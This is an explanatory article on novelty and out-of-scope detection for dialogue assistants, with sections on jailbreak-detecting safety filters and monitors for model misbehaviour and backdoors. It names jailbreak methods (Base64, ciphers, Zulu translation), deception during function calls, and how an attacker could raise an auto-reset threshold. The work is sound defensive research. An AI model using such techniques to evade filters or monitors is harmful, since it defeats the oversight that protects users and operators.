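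Barkley and colleagues found that gating Qwen3-4B with their diffusion-based score, ReSCOPED, added 5.4 ms per message on one NVIDIA 4090 graphics card. The marginal Mahalanobis distance, which is about as accurate on this model, should add even less time. With 2,560-dimensional embeddings, it takes about 6.6 million multiplications, less than 0.2% of what a model with 4 billion parameters needs to process one token.

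Barkley and colleagues also scored a query after each token, using the average of the hidden states so far. The first few scores were unstable. In their example, the score of a supported query fell below the threshold as more tokens arrived, while the score of an unsupported one stayed above it for most of the query's length. This illustrates how a gate could work, but they did not test one on live traffic.

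An operator who cannot read the model's hidden states needs a separate encoder. In *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026) studied a smartwatch assistant that gives health support to older and chronically ill people. Computing an embedding took about 40 ms, and a linear classifier then took less than 0.1 ms to predict whether the user had meant to address the assistant. GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial generative model, took 637 ms and was less accurate.

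### How many alarms are right?

Suppose an assistant receives 100,000 messages, 1% of them unfamiliar. The detector accepts 95% of familiar messages and catches 80% of unfamiliar ones. It raises 800 true alarms and 4,950 false ones, so only about 14% of its alarms are right. In general, if a share π of messages is unfamiliar, the detector catches a share r of them, and it wrongly flags a share f of familiar messages, the share of alarms that are right is

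πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

The table varies these numbers. The catch rates are assumptions.

| Unfamiliar messages | Familiar accepted | Unfamiliar caught | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 80% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 1% | 95% | 100% | 1,000 | 4,950 | 17% |
| 1% | 99% | 60% | 600 | 990 | 38% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 30% | 300 | 99 | 75% |
| 18% | 95% | 80% | 14,400 | 4,100 | 78% |

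Catching every unfamiliar message would barely increase the share of alarms that are right, because the false alarms come from familiar messages. The last row has roughly the same mix of familiar and unfamiliar messages as Podolskiy and colleagues' CLINC150 test set, which contains 4,500 supported queries and 1,000 unsupported ones. Their fine-tuned RoBERTa caught 92.7% of the unsupported queries at the threshold that accepts 95% of supported ones. About 80% of its alarms would be right on the test set, but only 16% would be right in traffic with 1% unfamiliar messages.

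An operator would often want to accept 99% or more of familiar messages. FPR95 is measured at 95% acceptance, so it does not show how many unfamiliar messages a detector catches at that higher setting. Setting a threshold for a higher acceptance rate also takes more data, since only about one in a thousand held-out familiar messages lies beyond a 99.9% threshold.

Comparisons based on recall can be misleading for the same reason. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) reports that Claude, a large generative model, caught 85.6% of unsupported CLINC150 queries, while a fine-tuned RoBERTa caught 58.1%. Their F1 scores, which combine recall with the share of alarms that are correct, were 85.0 and 73.0. Together, these figures imply that about 84% of Claude's alarms and about 98% of RoBERTa's were correct. If the test had the usual mix of queries and the error rates stayed the same in traffic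 with 1% unfamiliar messages, about 20% of Claude's alarms and about 70% of RoBERTa's would be correct.

The smartwatch study provides some evidence of what alarms contain in practice. The assistant gave a fallback reply whenever its intent classifier's confidence was too low, which happened for 6–7% of requests. Schneider and colleagues labelled 3,030 different utterances that had triggered this reply over six months:

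| Type of utterance | Share |
|---|---|
| Unintended speech, such as a television or a conversation with someone else | 70.6% |
| Supported request | 24.1% |
| Clear but unsupported request | 3.4% |
| Unclear or multiple requests | 1.9% |

So about a quarter of these alarms were false. That share is much lower than in the arithmetic above, mainly because the microphone picked up so much unintended speech. The shares are only a rough guide to traffic, since Schneider and colleagues removed duplicates and mid-dialogue replies. The sample also lacks unsupported requests that the classifier had accepted with high confidence.

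Each type calls for a different response. The assistant should ignore a television, explain its limits after an unsupported request and try again after a supported one. A novelty score alone is not enough to select the right response, but an operator who has collected and labelled past alarms can train a classifier to do so. In cross-validation, the best linear classifier kept 90% of the utterances meant for the assistant. Its reported precision implies that it let through about 9% of the unintended ones.

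### Gates in dialogue systems

A person spending half a minute on each of the 5,750 alarms in the first example would need 48 hours to check them all. Several dialogue systems therefore use a first score that takes little compute and send only doubtful messages to a larger model. If the larger model confirmed 90% of the true alarms and 10% of the false ones, it would leave 720 true and 495 false alarms, so 59% of the remaining alarms would be true.

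Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, built such a system around a DistilBERT intent classifier that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day. Their method works in three steps:

1. The classifier proposes its three most likely intents.
2. A second component tries to reconstruct the message's embedding from a small set of typical ones. The reconstruction error serves as the novelty score.
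3. If the error exceeds a threshold, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B chooses between the three intents and "out of scope".

Training the larger model requires no unfamiliar messages. Each training utterance appears once with the classifier's candidates and the correct intent, and once with three wrong intents and the answer "out of scope".

Zaera and colleagues tested the method on 6,492 recorded user messages with 42 intents. When they sent every message to the fine-tuned Llama, it flagged 69.8% of the out-of-scope messages, but just 50.8% of the messages it flagged were out of scope. Without fine-tuning, it flagged 40.3% of the out-of-scope messages, and a similar share of its flags were correct.

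Sending fewer messages to Llama did not reduce quality. The overall F1 was 0.852 when the fewest messages went to Llama, 0.857 when a moderate number did and 0.850 when all of them did. When Llama was not fine-tuned, sending more messages to it lowered F1 from 0.831 to 0.748.

A Mahalanobis gate can also come first and reject messages outright. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*, use a frozen encoder with 22 million parameters and split each intent's training texts into two clusters. For each cluster, they compute a Mahalanobis distance with a diagonal covariance matrix, which rescales each coordinate separately. The cluster's radius is

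radius = mean distance + λ · standard deviation of the distances.

The gate accepts a message that falls within the radius of at least one cluster. Two other models then classify the message's domain and intent.

The gate detected unfamiliar messages well, but the system handled familiar ones poorly. With three quarters of CLINC150's intents treated as familiar, the system's F1 on unfamiliar messages was 87.1, compared with 86.0 for the best earlier method tested. Its average F1 over the familiar intents was 66.3, compared with that method's 88.4. Xu, Kang and Lü blame the models that follow the gate for the lower score. The gate may contribute too, because the researchers set λ to 0.5 on this dataset. If a cluster's distances are roughly normal, the resulting radius excludes about 31% of the cluster's own training texts, although another cluster may still accept some of them.

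A high F1 score on unfamiliar messages can also reflect how many of the test messages are unfamiliar. Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues (2025) tested *DROID*, a classifier with two frozen encoders and a threshold on the softmax probability. Its training data included questions from an unrelated dataset and artificial outliers made by mixing the embeddings of two intents. On CLINC150 with a quarter of the intents familiar, its F1 on unfamiliar messages was 98.6. But 80% of the test messages were unfamiliar, so a system that rejected everything would score 88.9. The baseline that combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers scored only 84.9.

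### A safety filter that updates itself

A safety filter decides whether a prompt is safe before it reaches a generative model. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested LlamaGuard, a widely used filter, on 100 unsafe prompts. It blocked 72% of them when they were plainly worded, but only 12% when they were encoded in Base64, which writes data as letters and digits. The researchers' own filter uses the Mahalanobis distance to detect such new forms of attack and then trains on them.

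AdaptiveGuard is a GPT-2 model with 137 million parameters, fine-tuned to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. It averages the token vectors from the second-to-last layer and measures the distance from that average to the nearer of the "safe" and "unsafe" class means. A prompt counts as unfamiliar if this distance exceeds the 99th percentile of the training distances. The model is then updated with LoRA.

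Yang, Fu and colleagues tested the detector on 954 ordinary prompts and 1,050 jailbreaks, which are prompts rewritten to get past safety measures. The jailbreaks came from ten attacks, including ciphers, program code and translation into Zulu. The detector caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks.

These figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 3.5% of the ordinary prompts instead of the intended 1%, probably because Yang, Fu and colleagues set the threshold on training prompts rather than held-out ones. If 1% of traffic were jailbreaks, about 22% of alarms would be correct at the same error rates.

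The test was also fairly easy. The ordinary training prompts were all shorter than 100 characters, while many jailbreak templates are far longer, and encoded prompts look nothing like normal language. The filter was also trained on 17,176 other jailbreaks, with an additional loss that separates them from ordinary prompts.

When trained on the detected jailbreaks, the filter reached its best blocking rate on an attack after a median of two updates, each on one prompt, compared with four for LlamaGuard. The filter's F1 on ordinary prompts remained around 85%. A single filter that learned all ten attacks in sequence blocked every held-out jailbreak, with the jailbreaks from each attack tested after the updates for that attack. The filter classified a prompt in 0.01 seconds, compared with 1.10 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter LlamaGuard.

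However, Yang, Fu and colleagues ran these updates only on jailbreaks that the detector had correctly flagged. A live filter would also flag some harmless prompts. If it were updated to treat every flagged prompt as unsafe, each false alarm could make it block more legitimate requests, so a person or another model should check flagged prompts before each update. The work grew out of a project with the toll-road operator Transurban, but the tests used public prompts, not messages from its customers.

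### Detecting anomalous model behaviour

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) applies the same distances to misbehaviour by the model itself. Its benchmark, MOOD, covers kinds of misbehaviour that a monitor's developers did not foresee. Adding novelty detectors, including the Mahalanobis distance, to guard models (classifiers trained to recognise harmful content) improved detection. But even the best detectors missed most cases on some datasets, including those on insecure code and deception when the model calls external functions.

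*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how the last token's hidden state changes from each layer to the next. It scores each change with a diagonal Mahalanobis distance and combines these scores into one before the model generates an answer. If the combined score is too high, the system abstains. The method monitors all layers because the signs of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker has trained into a model, appear at different depths in different models. They are strongest in the middle layers of Llama 3 and in the late layers of Gemma 2.

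### What gets through

On CLINC150, Podolskiy and colleagues' detector misclassified "read my friend's text message" as a request to send one, which the system supports. The requests share a topic and most of their vocabulary, and the training data contain no other intent about text messages from which the model could learn to distinguish reading from sending. An assistant that acts on the nearest intent would start writing a message instead of reading one aloud.

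Some of the most serious apparent errors were labeling mistakes. The dataset marks "give me the weather forecast for today" as unsupported, although the assistant has a weather intent, so the detector was right to accept it. Such mistakes limit how low the measured error can go. If 2% of the queries marked as unsupported were really supported, a perfect detector that accepts 95% of familiar queries would have a measured FPR95 of 1.9%.

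Wording can also cause false alarms. On ROSTD, some errors occurred because familiar test queries used different words from the training queries for the same intents. In the smartwatch data, speech recognition added to the problem by sometimes turning the German word "Tassen" (cups) into "Tasten" (buttons).

### Drift and recalibration

Familiar traffic changes when a company launches products, reaches new users or replaces its speech recogniser, and even a modest change can produce many false alarms. Suppose the novelty scores of familiar messages follow a normal distribution and the threshold accepts 95% of those messages. If such a change raises every score by half a standard deviation, the detector flags 12.6% of familiar messages instead of 5%. In the first example, false alarms would rise from 4,950 to about 12,500.

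In an extreme case from MOOD, the Mahalanobis detector flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations in Swahili. Adding 20 of these conversations to the detector's training data reduced the rate to 7.6%.

The covariance matrix can explain why so few examples are enough. Suppose a detector with one overall mean has N familiar texts, with variance v along some direction, and the new texts are shifted by d along it with the same variance. If the operator adds n new texts, which then make up a share p = n/(N + n) of the data, the shift's contribution to the squared distance changes from d²/v to

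(1 − p)²d² / (v + p(1 − p)d²).

This can never exceed N/n, however large the shift. With N = 1,000, n = 20, v = 1 and d = 30, the contribution falls from 900 to about 47. But harmful texts in Swahili would get the same reduction. The researchers report that overall detection of misbehaviour stayed similarly high, which does not show whether the detector still catches it in Swahili.

An operator can watch for drift by tracking the share of messages that raise an alarm. In the first example the expected share is 5.75%, so a sudden rise would suggest a change in familiar traffic, a wave of unfamiliar messages or an attack. Automatically resetting the threshold to the 95th percentile of recent traffic would hide such a rise and let an attacker raise the threshold by sending many unusual messages. It is safer to recalibrate on a sample of recent messages that people have checked.

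Fine-tuning moves the embeddings, so after a model update the operator must recompute the class means, covariance matrix and threshold, even if classification accuracy stays the same. The same applies to AdaptiveGuard's LoRA updates. Yang, Fu and colleagues selected the jailbreaks for those updates beforehand, so their test does not show how well the detector works after an update.

Changes to the list of intents can require a new classifier too. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, a RoBERTa classifier trained for one app had an accuracy of 96.8% on that app and 0% on a second, because it could not output the second app's labels. Claude, given each app's list of intents, reached about 94% on both. Rashwan and colleagues list DROID's fixed threshold and the lack of tests under drift as limitations.

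### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Arora and colleagues' film-review classifier was usually right on IMDB, even though the reviews were unfamiliar to it. A model can also misclassify familiar messages. An assistant with the 96.2% accuracy of Larson and colleagues' BERT would misclassify about 3,760 of the 99,000 familiar messages in the first example, nearly four times the number of unfamiliar messages.

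A novelty score may catch some of these mistakes. Zaera and colleagues found that their reconstruction error also helped identify familiar messages that the classifier had mislabeled, so their larger model can correct an intent as well as reject a message. But when a request looks ordinary, its distance may be normal even if the answer is wrong. Operators therefore need to measure errors on accepted messages separately, for example by having people check a random sample.
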